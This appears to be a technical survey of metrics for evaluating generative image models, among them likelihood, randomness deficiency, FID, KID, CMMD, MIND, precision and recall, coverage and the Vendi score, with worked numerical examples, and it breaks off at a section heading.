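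Even an exact likelihood can mislead on a finite test set. If a model gives zero probability to one in every million real photographs, its true log-likelihood is minus infinity, but a test set of 10,000 photographs has a 99% chance of containing none of the photographs that the model rules out. *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models* (Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that no method can reliably rank models by KL divergence from finite samples, because events too rare to appear in the sample can determine which model has the lower divergence.

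### The probability of a single image

An evaluator could instead ask how probable each generated image is under $P$, using a strong generative model as a stand-in for $P$. Theis uses a coin that lands heads 51% of the time to show the problem with this approach. The most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads. It is more than 300 million times as probable as any particular sequence with the expected 510 heads, yet anyone who saw it would suspect a fault. Sequences with about 510 heads turn up only because there are so many of them.

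Counting the heads would expose this fault, but checking for every such feature would not work, because every sequence has some feature that makes it unique and the test would reject everything. Probability densities also depend on how the evaluator records the data. Theis gives the example of a number $x$ whose density is highest near zero. If the evaluator records $e^{-x}$ instead, every value becomes equally likely, and the preference for small $x$ disappears.

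Image models behave like the coin. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, built a sampler that steers diffusion models towards images of high probability. Depending on the noise level at which the steering began, it produced blank images, cartoon-like drawings or blurry pictures, although the training data contained no cartoons. On CIFAR-10 they compared these images with 512 ordinary samples at each noise level, and none of those samples was more probable. They also blurred 192 face photographs at six strengths. Blurring always raised the probability, and stronger blurring raised it more.

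This seems to happen because these models give high probability to simple images. For the face model, an image's log-likelihood had a 97% correlation with its size as a PNG file, a common lossless format. The comparison included the blurred versions, which stretch the range of file sizes and probably raise the correlation. *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a similar result without deliberate blurring. Keeping the 10,000 most probable of 12,000 generated ImageNet pictures selected simple images with clean backgrounds, which were not necessarily good.

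Information theory offers a correction. For a long random sequence, the negative log-probability of a draw is almost always close to the entropy, so an image might count as realistic when

$$\left|-\log P(x)-H(P)\right|$$

is small. This condition is called weak typicality. It rejects the 1,000 heads if the threshold is tight enough, because they are too probable. But when the coin is fair, all sequences of ten tosses have a probability of 1 in 1,024, so 0000000000 is exactly as typical as 1100010100. Theis gives a visual counterpart, in which the "real" images are pure static with a bell-curve distribution. Typicality then constrains only the overall strength of the pattern, and a photograph could pass as static once someone had adjusted its contrast.

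In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) trained a model to estimate image probabilities and found that these probabilities vary significantly with image content. A narrow band around the entropy would then exclude many real photographs, and widening it would let in more fakes.

Theis argues that probability and typicality are the wrong tools for judging whether $x$ came from $P$, because both describe $x$ on the assumption that it did. Suppose a stranger tosses 30 heads in a row. With a fair coin, any particular sequence of 30 tosses has the same chance, about one in a billion. The heads are suspicious because a two-headed coin would produce them every time. Even if only one coin in a million has two heads, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 that this is one of them.

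### Randomness deficiency

To apply the same reasoning to images, an evaluator needs a list of alternative explanations. Theis takes the most general list available, every process that a computer program can describe. The resulting score is the randomness deficiency, which Theis also calls a universal critic:

$$U(x)=-\log_2 P(x)-K(x)$$

The term $-\log_2 P(x)$ is the number of bits needed to store $x$ with a code designed for real images. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs $x$. If $x$ came from $P$, no program is likely to describe it in far fewer bits than the code does, so $U$ is likely to be close to zero or negative. A large $U$ means that some program does describe $x$ in far fewer bits.

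For the 1,000 heads, the code needs 971 bits, while a program that prints "1" a thousand times might need 100, so $U\approx 870$. An ordinary sequence from the same coin needs about 1,000 bits either way, so its $U$ is near zero. Like the 1,000 heads, a blank image scores high, because the code for real photographs stores it in few bits but a program can describe it in even fewer. An image of static also scores high, because the code for real photographs needs far more bits than the shortest program for the image, which is about as long as the raw image.

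The size of $U$ has an exact interpretation. Since $P(x)\,2^{U(x)}=2^{-K(x)}$, and these quantities add up to at most 1 over all images, a genuine draw from $P$ has a score of $c$ or more with probability at most $2^{-c}$. Fewer than one real image in a million scores 20 or above. The score also has a guarantee against any rival explanation $Q$ that a program can describe:

$$U(x)\;\ge\;\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}-\log_2\frac{1}{\pi_Q}$$

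Here $\pi_Q$ is the prior weight of $Q$, and $\log_2(1/\pi_Q)$ is roughly the length of its description. So $U$ is as sensitive as a test designed for $Q$, apart from a fixed penalty that is small when $Q$ is simple. It is "universal" because the evaluator doesn't have to adapt it to each generator, whereas a GAN's discriminator has to be trained against a particular one.

Nobody can compute $K(x)$. Finding the shortest program would mean running every shorter one to check that it doesn't output $x$. Some of those never finish, and no general procedure can identify them. However, the length of $x$ after lossless compression, plus the length of the decompression program, gives an upper limit on $K(x)$. Theis describes work by Serrà and others on a problem in outlier detection, where models trained on one collection of images often gave higher probability to images from another. Replacing $K(x)$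 in the formula with the length of the image's PNG file nearly eliminated the problem. The correlation that Karczewski and colleagues found suggests why this worked. If log-likelihood mostly tracks how simple an image is, subtracting a direct measure of simplicity leaves the part that concerns the image's subject.

PNG compression exploits only a few kinds of regularity. Theis offers the universal critic as an ideal for judging practical scores, not as a replacement for them. The critic is stricter than a person, since with enough evidence it would detect flaws that no viewer could see.

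### From one image to a batch

A generator that returns the same flawless portrait every time passes any test of one image at a time, including $U$. Copies of training photographs pass too, and Theis accepts this because a training photograph is a realistic image. To detect either fault, the critic has to score several images together. Theis defines a batched version $U^B$, which scores $B$ images at once by comparing the probability of the whole batch under the alternative explanations with its probability under $P$. When the images are independent outputs of a generator $Q$, the average score per image satisfies

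$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)-\frac1B\log_2\frac1{\pi_Q}\;\le\;\frac1B\,\mathbb{E}[U^B]\;\le\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)$$

Scoring a batch divides the length of the generator's description among the images. The full length counts against detection when there is one image, but only a millionth of it counts per image when there are a million. As $B$ grows, the score approaches the KL divergence, which depends on the generator's whole distribution. This divergence averages over generated images, unlike the one in the likelihood formula, which averages over real images.

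The repeated portrait fails at $B=2$, because the second copy takes almost no extra bits to describe, but the code for real images uses as many bits on it as on the first. A program that stores 50,000 photographs and returns them at random takes a larger batch to detect. By the birthday paradox, a batch of 300 has about a 59% chance of containing a repeat, which would expose the program.

Compression researchers have used these critics to resolve a conflict between theory and practice. Their theory often requires decompressed images to have exactly the same distribution as real ones. Hamdi and Gündüz (2026) explain in *Lossy Compression, Realism, and Coordination* that the compressor and decompressor then need to share random bits in advance, often far more than the compressed file contains. They know of no report of a neural compression system needing these shared bits.

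Hamdi, Wagner and Gündüz (2025), in *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism*, replaced exact matching with the requirement that the average score of every computable critic stay bounded as images get larger. One such critic checks the longest run of heads in a series of coin tosses, which should be about ten in 1,000 fair tosses and is usually shorter in "random" sequences that people invent. Hamdi and colleagues proved that compression without any randomness can meet this requirement at the same file size and distortion as exact matching allows, so shared randomness matters only if the number of images the critic inspects grows exponentially with image size. The main result assumes that an image is a sequence of independent symbols, which real images are not, though Hamdi and colleagues argue that it extends to a larger set of sources.

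Compression without randomness can produce only a fixed list of images, one for each possible file. The theorem therefore means that a sufficiently long fixed list can be indistinguishable from the real population in any inspection that someone could carry out.

### Distance between distributions

Exact matching corresponds to an observer without such limits, the best possible one in the real-or-generated test that Blau and Michaeli describe. That observer names whichever source produces the image more often, which is why the success rate depends on total variation:

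$$p_{\text{success}}=\frac12\sum_x\max\{P(x),Q(x)\}=\frac12+\frac12\,d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q)$$

The total variation distance $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is half the sum of the absolute differences $|P(x)-Q(x)|$ over all $x$. The formula assumes that the observer knows both distributions exactly, as if from an infinite supply of examples.

| Generator | Total variation distance | Best observer's success |
|---|---|---|
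| Same distribution as real images | 0 | 50% |
| Perfect 99% of the time, otherwise static | 0.01 | 50.5% |
| Leaves out one of four equally common kinds of image | 0.25 | 62.5% |
| Static 99% of the time, otherwise perfect | 0.99 | 99.5% |
| The same flawless portrait every time | almost 1 | almost 100% |
| Random choice from 50,000 stored photographs | almost 1 | almost 100% |

A distance of zero guarantees both realism and diversity, because a generator that made impossible images or left out real ones would have a different distribution. The mixture that is mostly static loses almost no log-likelihood but gets close to the worst possible distance. However, the distance describes the generator as a whole, not individual images. The generator with a distance of 0.01 produces an obvious failure once in a hundred images, while the one with a distance of 0.25 never produces a bad image. Hamdi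 and colleagues consider the distance a poor match for human vision, because people easily spot a flaw in one image but miss many differences between collections.

Other distances between distributions also reach zero when the two match, but they rank imperfect generators differently. Theis and colleagues fitted a single bell curve to data that formed several clusters. Minimising the KL divergence from the data gave a wide curve that covered every cluster and the empty space between them. Minimising MMD or the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a distance related to GAN training, gave a curve that fitted one cluster well and missed the others. A generator like the wide curve makes more implausible images, while one like the narrow curve leaves out more of the population.

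### What a finite sample can miss

The evaluator has only samples, and total variation is very hard to estimate from them. Two separate sets of real photographs normally have no image in common, so comparing them image by image gives a distance of 1, the same as for the worst generator. Aiyer and colleagues assume that the evaluator knows both models exactly and can use any number of real samples. Even then, the best possible guarantee on a huge domain is that the chosen model's distance is at most three times the other's, plus a small error. The evaluator can reliably choose a model at distance 0.1 over one at 0.4, but not over one at 0.25.

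The difficulty comes from allowing every conceivable test. Total variation is the largest difference between $P$ and $Q$ in the pass rate of any yes-or-no test on images. Aiyer and colleagues show that evaluators can estimate the largest difference as precisely as they like if they restrict the tests to a family of limited flexibility. Two distributions then get a distance of zero if they differ only in ways that no test in the family detects. *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) reports a related theorem by Arora and others that a GAN's training score can be close to the optimum even though the generator produces only a limited number of distinct images, which depends on the size of the discriminator.

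Missing variety is especially easy to overlook. Suppose the real population consists of a million equally common kinds of photograph and a generator makes flawless examples of only half of them. The total variation distance is 0.5, so the ideal observer is right 75% of the time. An evaluator with 1,000 samples finds no flaw in any of them. The sample lacks at least 99.9% of the kinds, but so would 1,000 real photographs. The only clue is repetition, and it is weak. The chance that at least two of the 1,000 images are of the same kind is about 63% for the generator and 39% for real photographs. Theis and colleagues conclude that inspecting samples cannot detect this sort of failure, because the number of images anyone can process is tiny compared with the number of possible ones.

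Counting repeats, as in the birthday test, can also mislead. *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (2017), which introduced the test, describes a generator that returns one image 10% of the time and otherwise draws from an enormous variety. A batch of 20 will then contain a duplicate about 61% of the time, which suggests only a few hundred distinct images. That estimate is far too low, though the repeated image is itself a fault worth finding.

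Copying raises a different problem, because a copier's score depends on which real photographs the evaluator uses to represent $P$. If they are the training set, a program that returns stored training images at random matches them exactly and gets a distance of zero. A perfect generator makes new images, so its exact distance from the training set is close to 1. Using photographs the generator never saw removes the copier's advantage but does not reveal the copying. Hamdi and colleagues note that people could not distinguish natural images from images drawn at random from a very large fixed set. The ideal observer in the table detects the 50,000 stored photographs only because it knows which ones they are. An evaluator with access to the training set also has that list and can look for copies directly, provided the comparison tolerates small changes such as a shift of a few pixels.

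## Statistical comparison: a set of generated images against a set of real ones

Set-level metrics use a collection of real photographs as the reference instead of a single original. The evaluator chooses photographs to represent the population and passes them and the generated images through the same encoder, which maps each image to a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The metric then measures how much the distribution of generated points differs from the distribution of real ones.

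The score therefore depends on the photographs and the encoder as well as on the generator. A flaw that leaves the features unchanged does not affect the score. Each metric also detects only some kinds of difference between the two sets of features.

### FID: means and covariances

FID, introduced in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017), is based on the fact that two distributions are the same if enough of their averages agree. These include the average of every feature, of every product of two features, of every product of three, and so on. For practical reasons, FID stops after products of two, which leaves the mean and the covariance. It then treats the features as if they followed a bell curve, because that distribution has the highest entropy for a given mean and covariance and so adds the fewest further assumptions.

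To compute FID, an evaluator generates 50,000 images and runs each through Inception-v3. The program records the 2,048 numbers in the network's last pooling layer, close to the point where the network assigns a category. Averaging over all the images gives a mean vector $\mu_g$. The covariance matrix $\Sigma_g$ records how much each feature varies and how far each pair of features rises and falls together. The same calculation on the real photographs, usually the training set, gives $\mu_r$ and $\Sigma_r$. The Fréchet formula combines the four:

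$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\operatorname{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

The first term is the squared distance between the means. In the second, $\operatorname{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries of the matrix, and the total is zero when the two covariances match.

With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the real values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the generated ones have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.8, the distance is $0.5^2+0.2^2=0.29$. This is also the smallest average squared move that turns one bell curve into the other, called the squared Wasserstein-2 distance. Moving each real value $z$ to $0.5+0.8z$ achieves this minimum.

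The formula gives a misleading answer when the features don't follow a bell curve. Take a generated feature that is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance. Its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1, so its Fréchet distance from a standard bell curve is exactly 0. If the feature measured apparent age, a generator could get a perfect score by producing only young and old people when the real population is mostly middle-aged. *Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the problem in two dimensions by starting with four bell curves lying on top of each other and moving them apart while holding the overall mean and covariance fixed. The Fréchet distance from the original bell curve stayed at 0.0 throughout, while a kernel-based distance rose from 0 to 244.9.

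Inception features are far from normally distributed. Jayasumana and colleagues applied three standard tests of normality to the features of 30,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and all three rejected normality with near certainty. They expected this, because a network that separates photographs into 1,000 categories should produce at least 1,000 clusters. Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018), in *Demystifying MMD GANs*, add that the features are never negative and that about 2% of them are exactly zero. FID scores aren't necessarily wrong as a result, but a low score shows only that the means and covariances of the features agree.

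FID also depends on the number of images. Two samples of real photographs have slightly different averages by chance, and the formula squares the differences, so these errors add up across features instead of cancelling. For one feature with variance 1, the expected squared difference between two averages of $n$ images is $2/n$. This is small when $n$ is large, but there are 2,048 features, and the covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries to estimate. With 2,048 images or fewer, the estimated matrix has no variation in some directions.

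Bińkowski and colleagues measured the effect by comparing the training photographs of CIFAR-10 with its test photographs. Both sets are real, so the score should be about zero, but FID was about 8.1 with 10,000 images. A score therefore means little without a real-versus-real baseline at the same sample size. On bedroom photographs, real test images scored 2.49 and the best GAN in the study scored 31.95. Matching the sample size doesn't remove the problem entirely, because the error also depends on the generator. Bińkowski and colleagues constructed a case with 2,048 features in which the worse of two models reliably got the better score, even with 50,000 samples. Repeated estimates agreed closely, so an evaluator would have seen no sign of the error.

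### KID and CMMD: average similarities

Kernel metrics don't fit a curve to the features. They use the MMD, the family that includes the energy distance, and compare average similarities within and between the two sets. Bińkowski and colleagues proposed the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which keeps the Inception features and measures similarity with a cubic kernel, where $d$ is the number of features:

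$$k(x,y)=\left(\tfrac1d\,x^{\top}y+1\right)^3$$

Multiplying this out for a single feature shows what KID compares. The kernel becomes $1+3xy+3x^2y^2+x^3y^3$, so

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=3\,(m_1-m_1')^2+3\,(m_2-m_2')^2+(m_3-m_3')^2$$

Here $m_1$, $m_2$ and $m_3$ are the averages of the real values, their squares and their cubes, and $m_1'$, $m_2'$ and $m_3'$ are the same averages for the generated values. The cubes measure skew, which FID does not. Consider a feature that equals 2 a fifth of the time and $-0.5$ otherwise. It has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so its Fréchet distance from the standard bell curve is 0. But its cubes average 1.5, compared with 0 for the bell curve, which gives a squared MMD of 2.25.

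The feature that is $+1$ or $-1$ still scores 0, because the average of its cubes is also 0. Its averages first differ from the bell curve's at the fourth power, where its average is 1 and the bell curve's is 3. *The DynaCell Evaluation Suite for Dynamic 3D Virtual Staining of Live Cells* (2026), which uses KID on computer-generated microscope images, warns for this reason that a low KID does not necessarily mean that the predictions cover the whole experimental distribution.

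The practical gain over FID is an unbiased estimate, meaning one whose errors average out to zero. For $n$ real images $x_i$ and $n$ generated images $y_i$, it is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}{}^2=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(y_i,y_j)-\frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j)$$

The first two sums leave out pairs that compare an image with itself, which would inflate the similarity within each set. The estimate can be negative. For example, if both sets consist of the values 0 and 1, the similarity within each set is $k(0,1)=1$, the average similarity between them is $(1+1+1+8)/4=2.75$, and the estimate is $1+1-5.5=-3.5$. With two images per set the estimate is very noisy, but it averages zero over many draws when both sets come from the same population. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, KID was already close to zero at 2,000 images, where FID was still large. The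 number of comparisons grows with the square of $n$, so Bińkowski and colleagues drew 1,000 images at a time and averaged 100 estimates.

Jayasumana and colleagues changed both the kernel and the encoder. Their metric, CMMD, applies a Gaussian kernel to CLIP features:

$$k(x,y)=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The similarity is 1 for identical features and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate that the width $\sigma$ controls. This kernel is characteristic, meaning that the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so it detects the feature that is $+1$ or $-1$. With $\sigma=1$, the average similarity is 0.568 within the generated set, 0.577 within the real set and 0.551 between them, which gives a squared MMD of 0.044.

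CMMD uses $\sigma=10$ and multiplies the result by 1,000 to make it easier to read. The argument for using CLIP instead of Inception-v3 is that CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images of complex scenes, while Inception-v3 was trained on about a million photographs with one prominent object each. CLIP features failed the same normality tests, so changing the encoder alone would not have justified the Fréchet formula.

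The MMD can be too small to detect even when it is zero only for identical distributions. In the one-feature example, raising the kernel width $\sigma$ from 1 to 10 shrinks the squared MMD from 0.044 to less than $10^{-8}$, far below the sampling error of any realistic test. The width therefore has to suit the spread of the features, although Jayasumana and colleagues found that it made little difference to the trends in their experiments. *M3-Score* (2026), a set of metrics for generated radiology images, averages over several widths scaled to the median distance between images.

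### The Monge Inception Distance: sorting along random lines

*MIND* (Berthet, Wu and colleagues, 2026) returns to the Wasserstein distance but does not assume that the data follow bell curves. The distance measures how far points must move to turn one set into the other, as the smallest possible average of the squared moves. In thousands of dimensions it is slow to compute, and the estimate improves extremely slowly as the sample grows. In one dimension, the program only has to sort both lists of numbers, pair them in order, and average the squared gaps.

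Their Monge Inception Distance (MIND) turns the hard problem into many easy ones. It draws a random direction $u$ in feature space, records how far along that direction each image lies, sorts the real and generated values, and averages the squared gaps. It repeats this for $M$ directions and averages the results:

$$\mathrm{MIND}=\frac{3d}{nM}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left|\operatorname{sort}(u_i^{\top}X)_j-\operatorname{sort}(u_i^{\top}Y)_j\right|^2$$

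Here $X$ and $Y$ are the two sets of feature vectors. Between 100 and 1,000 directions are enough. The factor $3d$, about 6,000 for Inception features, only scales the distance to be close to familiar FID values. With infinitely many images and directions, the distance is zero only if the two feature distributions are identical.

The feature that takes only the values $+1$ and $-1$ shows the difference from FID. Sorting pairs the lower half of the bell curve with $-1$ and the upper half with $+1$, and the average squared gap is 0.40. The next table compares each generated feature with a standard bell curve. The columns use different scales, so what matters is whether each value is zero.

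| Generated feature | Fréchet formula | Cubic kernel | Gaussian kernel, σ = 1 | Sorted gaps, unscaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, mean 0.5, deviation 0.8 | 0.29 | 1.96 | 0.066 | 0.29 |
| 2 a fifth of the time, otherwise −0.5 | 0 | 2.25 | 0.105 | 0.60 |
| +1 or −1 equally often | 0 | 0 | 0.044 | 0.40 |

Berthet and colleagues also found that MIND needs fewer images than FID. On ImageNet at 64×64 pixels, MIND reliably separated a diffusion model's output from real images with 5,000 samples, while FID needed more than 10,000. Over a training run, MIND with 5,000 samples closely tracked FID with 50,000. Kernel metrics did about as well at ranking versions of a model from different stages of training, so MIND's advantage over them is mainly speed and memory.

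Another test exploited FID's reliance on means and covariances. Berthet and colleagues took 4,096 copies of one image and altered each one imperceptibly to push its features towards a target chosen to reproduce the mean and covariance of real photographs. FID fell to 11.2% of its starting value, a Gaussian-kernel MMD to 12.2%, and MIND to 31.1%. Ordinary generators don't attack the metric in this way, but the experiment shows how far these scores can move without any visible change in the images. Berthet and colleagues also state that MIND isn't designed to judge aesthetics or whether text in an image is legible.

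### Scores better than real photographs

Any of these distances can use any encoder, and the choice of encoder can change which generator scores best. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports an FID of 1.68 for ImageNet's validation photographs against its training set. Many recent generators score around or below 1.5, although people can still clearly tell their images from real ones. This is possible because a generator can match the training set's means and covariances more closely than a new sample of photographs does.

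Yang and colleagues trained a generator to lower FID directly, which brought it down to 0.72. When they instead trained it to lower the Fréchet distance computed on features from newer encoders, the images looked better but the FID was worse. FID therefore no longer reliably ranks the best ImageNet generators.

They propose replacing the raw Fréchet distance with a ratio. For each encoder, they divide the generated images' distance from the training set by the validation photographs' distance from the same set. A value of 1 means that the generated images are as close to the training set as new real photographs are. The ratio also puts encoders on a common scale, since raw distances can differ by orders of magnitude between encoders. Their best generator's ratio averaged 1.89 over six encoders, a gap that FID alone does not show.

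### Precision and recall

A single distance can't show whether a generator's images are poor or lack variety. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this with four versions of StyleGAN, a generator of faces. One produced high-quality faces with limited variety and another produced varied faces that were nearly all broken, yet their FIDs were almost equal. The same study tested a class-conditional GAN trained on ImageNet. Its lemons and broccoli had good FIDs even though the generator missed much of their variety, because these categories vary little to begin with.

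Kynkäänniemi and colleagues therefore report two numbers. Precision is the share of generated images that fall in the region of feature space that real images occupy. Recall is the share of real images that fall in the region that generated images occupy. To estimate a region from a finite set, they draw a ball around each point that reaches its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the same set, and take the union of the balls. They use $k=3$, 50,000 images from each source, and features from VGG-16, another network trained to classify photographs.

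For example, suppose there is a single feature, $k=1$, the real values are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the generated values are 0.1, 0.25, 1.1 and 10. Each real value is 1 away from its nearest real neighbour, so the real balls together cover the line from −1 to 4. Three of the four generated values fall inside that range, so the precision is 0.75.

For recall, the balls go around the generated values:

| Generated value | Distance to nearest generated value | Ball | Real values inside |
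|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 | −0.05 to 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.40 | none |
| 1.1 | 0.85 | 0.25 to 1.95 | 1 |
| 10 | 8.9 | 1.1 to 18.9 | 2, 3 |

Every real value is inside some ball, so recall is 1.0. But the real values 2 and 3 are covered only by the ball around 10, a generated value unlike any real one. Without that ball, recall falls to 0.5, so one bad image has made the generator look more diverse.

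### Density and coverage

Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, designed two replacements that draw balls only around real images, which contain fewer outliers. Density counts how many real balls contain each generated image, instead of checking whether at least one does. Coverage is the share of real balls that contain at least one generated image. With $N$ real images $X_i$, $M$ generated images $Y_j$, and $B_i$ for the ball around $X_i$,

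$$\text{density}=\frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\#\{i: Y_j\in B_i\},\qquad \text{coverage}=\frac1N\,\#\{i: B_i\text{ contains some }Y_j\}$$

In the example, 0.1, 0.25 and 1.1 each lie in two real balls and 10 lies in none, so density is $6/4=1.5$. The balls around 0, 1 and 2 each contain a generated value, but the ball around 3 doesn't, so coverage is 0.75.

| Score | With the outlier | Without it |
|---|---|---|
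| Precision | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| Recall | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Density | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Coverage | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A generated outlier doesn't change coverage, because it can't enlarge a ball around a real point. Density can exceed 1, and it rises when generated images cluster where real images are densest, so a high value is not always good.

Naeem and colleagues also calculated the scores expected of a perfect generator. Its expected density is 1. Its expected coverage depends on the $k$ images closest to a given real image when the real and generated images are mixed. If the sets are large and equal in size, each of these $k$ images is equally likely to be real or generated, and the ball contains no generated image only when all $k$ are real. Expected coverage is therefore about $1-1/2^k$, or 0.969 with $k=5$ and 10,000 images of each kind. Precision and recall have no simple formula, and their values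 for two identical distributions vary with the type of data, so an evaluator who uses them has to measure a baseline by comparing real images with other real images.

### Presence and proportion

Under coverage and recall, a kind of image counts as present if a single generated image comes close enough. Suppose half of the real photographs show cats and half show dogs, and a generator makes flawless pictures, 90% of them cats. Both sets occupy the same region, so with enough samples precision and recall are both 1.

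Sykes, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models*, estimate a whole curve of paired values instead, an idea that other researchers introduced in 2018. For real distribution $P$, generated distribution $Q$ and any positive number $\lambda$, the curve contains the point

$$\alpha_\lambda=\sum_x\min\{\lambda P(x),\,Q(x)\},\qquad \beta_\lambda=\frac{\alpha_\lambda}{\lambda}$$

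The precision $\alpha$ is a share of the generator's output and the recall $\beta$ is a share of the real population, chosen so that both shares contain the same mixture of images. In the example, 10 cats and 10 dogs out of every 100 generated images match the proportions of the whole real population, so one point on the curve has precision 0.2 and recall 1. The generator's entire output has the same mixture as a subset containing 56% of the real population, which gives precision 1 and recall 0.56. With $\lambda=1$, both values are 0.6, which is 1 minus the total variation distance. A perfect generator's curve would reach precision 1 and recall 1 at the same point.

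Sykes and colleagues estimate the curve by classifying images as real or generated. A classifier's weighted error is $\lambda$ times the share of real images it labels as generated, plus the share of generated images it labels as real. The smallest weighted error that any classifier can reach is $\alpha_\lambda$. Earlier work trained a neural network for every point on the curve. Sykes and colleagues replace the networks with a vote among nearest neighbours, using some of the images as the neighbours and the rest to measure the weighted error. They prove that the expected estimate approaches the true value as the sample grows, provided that the number of neighbours also grows, but more slowly. For a related estimator, their bound on the estimation error gets exponentially worse with the number of dimensions, so the guarantee may be weak at realistic sample sizes.

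*CADMA* (2026), from researchers at Queen Mary University of London and the University of Bedfordshire, keeps the balls around real images but lets each generated image count only once. It pairs real images with generated images inside their balls, using no image twice, and finds the largest possible number of pairs. Dividing that number by the number of real images gives the "capacity-aware" coverage. Ordinary coverage minus capacity-aware coverage is the fraction of real images that have a generated image in their ball but no partner, which *CADMA* calls mode dropping. Its mode-collapse score measures generated images that lie inside some ball but have no partner.

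With the real values 0, 1, 2 and 3 again and $k=1$, two bad generators get the same coverage:

| Score | Generated values 1.1, 10, 11, 12 | Generated values 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Capacity-aware coverage | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Mode dropping | 0.25 | 0 |
| Mode collapse | 0 | 0.5 |

The first generator makes one plausible image, which lies in two balls but can fill only one place. The second makes four nearly identical plausible images, two of which are surplus.

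The mode-dropping score falls again when a kind of image disappears completely, because the balls around real images of that kind then contain no generated images and ordinary coverage stops counting them too. A score near zero can therefore mean either that nothing is wrong or that whole categories are missing, and only the capacity-aware coverage distinguishes the two cases.

*CADMA* uses DINOv2 features and $k=70$, and caps each radius at the average so that isolated photographs don't get very large balls. The pairing identifies particular images, which an evaluator can inspect. For StyleGAN-XL, a large GAN, trained on CIFAR-10, the surplus included many similar red cars, the scarce images included ostrich-like birds, and the missing ones included roosters and old-style aircraft. The results depend on the encoder, on $k$, and on using equal numbers of real and generated images.

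### Diversity without real images

*The Vendi Score* (2022) measures variety within one set and needs no real photographs. The evaluator chooses a similarity function that equals 1 for identical images, computes it for every pair among $n$ images, and puts the results in an $n\times n$ matrix $K$. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K/n$ add up to 1, so they act like the shares of different kinds of image in the set. The score is

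$$\mathrm{VS}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Big)$$

The score is an effective number of distinct images. For $n$ images with no similarity to each other, every eigenvalue is $1/n$ and the score is $n$. For $n$ copies of one image, one eigenvalue is 1 and the score is 1. Two images with a similarity of 0.5 have eigenvalues 0.75 and 0.25 and a score of 1.75.

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds a setting $q$, called the order, which controls how much rare images count. For ten images, nine identical and one completely different, the score is 1.90 at order 0.1, 1.38 at order 1 (the original version) and 1.11 at infinite order. Low orders count the rare image almost fully, while the score at infinite order depends only on the largest group's share of the images. The paper recommends an order between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity and infinite order for detecting duplication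 and memorisation, together with a separate metric of image quality.

The quality metric is necessary because the Vendi score, like MS-SSIM, could rate static as highly diverse. The infinite-order Vendi score detects memorisation only when it causes repetition within the generated set, so it would not detect copying by a program that returned 50,000 different training photographs.

### Single images and copied images

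Like total variation, the distances between sets describe a generator as a whole, so one bad image barely changes them. In the one-feature case, replacing one of 50,000 values from a standard bell curve with an extreme value of 10 moves the mean by 0.0002 and the standard deviation by about 0.001, which raises the Fréchet distance by about a millionth. An image of pure static among 50,000 portraits would be just as hard to detect from these distances.

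Precision classifies each image by whether it falls inside the real region, and Kynkäänniemi and colleagues extended it to rate individual samples. But the result depends on which photographs are nearby. A flawless portrait of an unusual face can fall outside every ball, and a distorted face can fall inside a large ball around an isolated photograph.

Like total variation, these metrics give good scores to copies of training images when the training set is the reference. A random sample of 50,000 ImageNet training photographs should get an FID at least as good as the validation photographs' 1.68, because it differs from the reference set only by sampling error.

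*Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (2020) shows that copying two training images can be enough for perfect precision and recall. If the generated set contains only the two training images that lie farthest apart, each is the other's nearest neighbour, so their balls are large enough to contain every training image. For example, if the real values are 0, 1, 2 and 3, the generated values 0 and 3 get balls of radius 3, and precision and recall are both 1. Using sets of equal size prevents this. If a generator filled a set of 50,000 by repeating the two images, every copy would have an identical neighbour, the balls would shrink to points, and recall would fall almost to zero. Equal sizes don't help against a program that copies many different photographs. *M3-Score* reports memorisation separately from fidelity and coverage, so that good results on those two can't hide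 it.

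## Controlled tests: do set-level metrics detect known defects?

When evaluators compare two new generators, nobody knows the correct ranking in advance, so they can't tell whether a score is wrong. Researchers can instead test metrics on cases where they know what to expect. They damage real images in a known way, construct two populations that plainly differ, or train the same generator several times, and then check whether the scores match their expectations.

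### Visual noise that scores better than photographs

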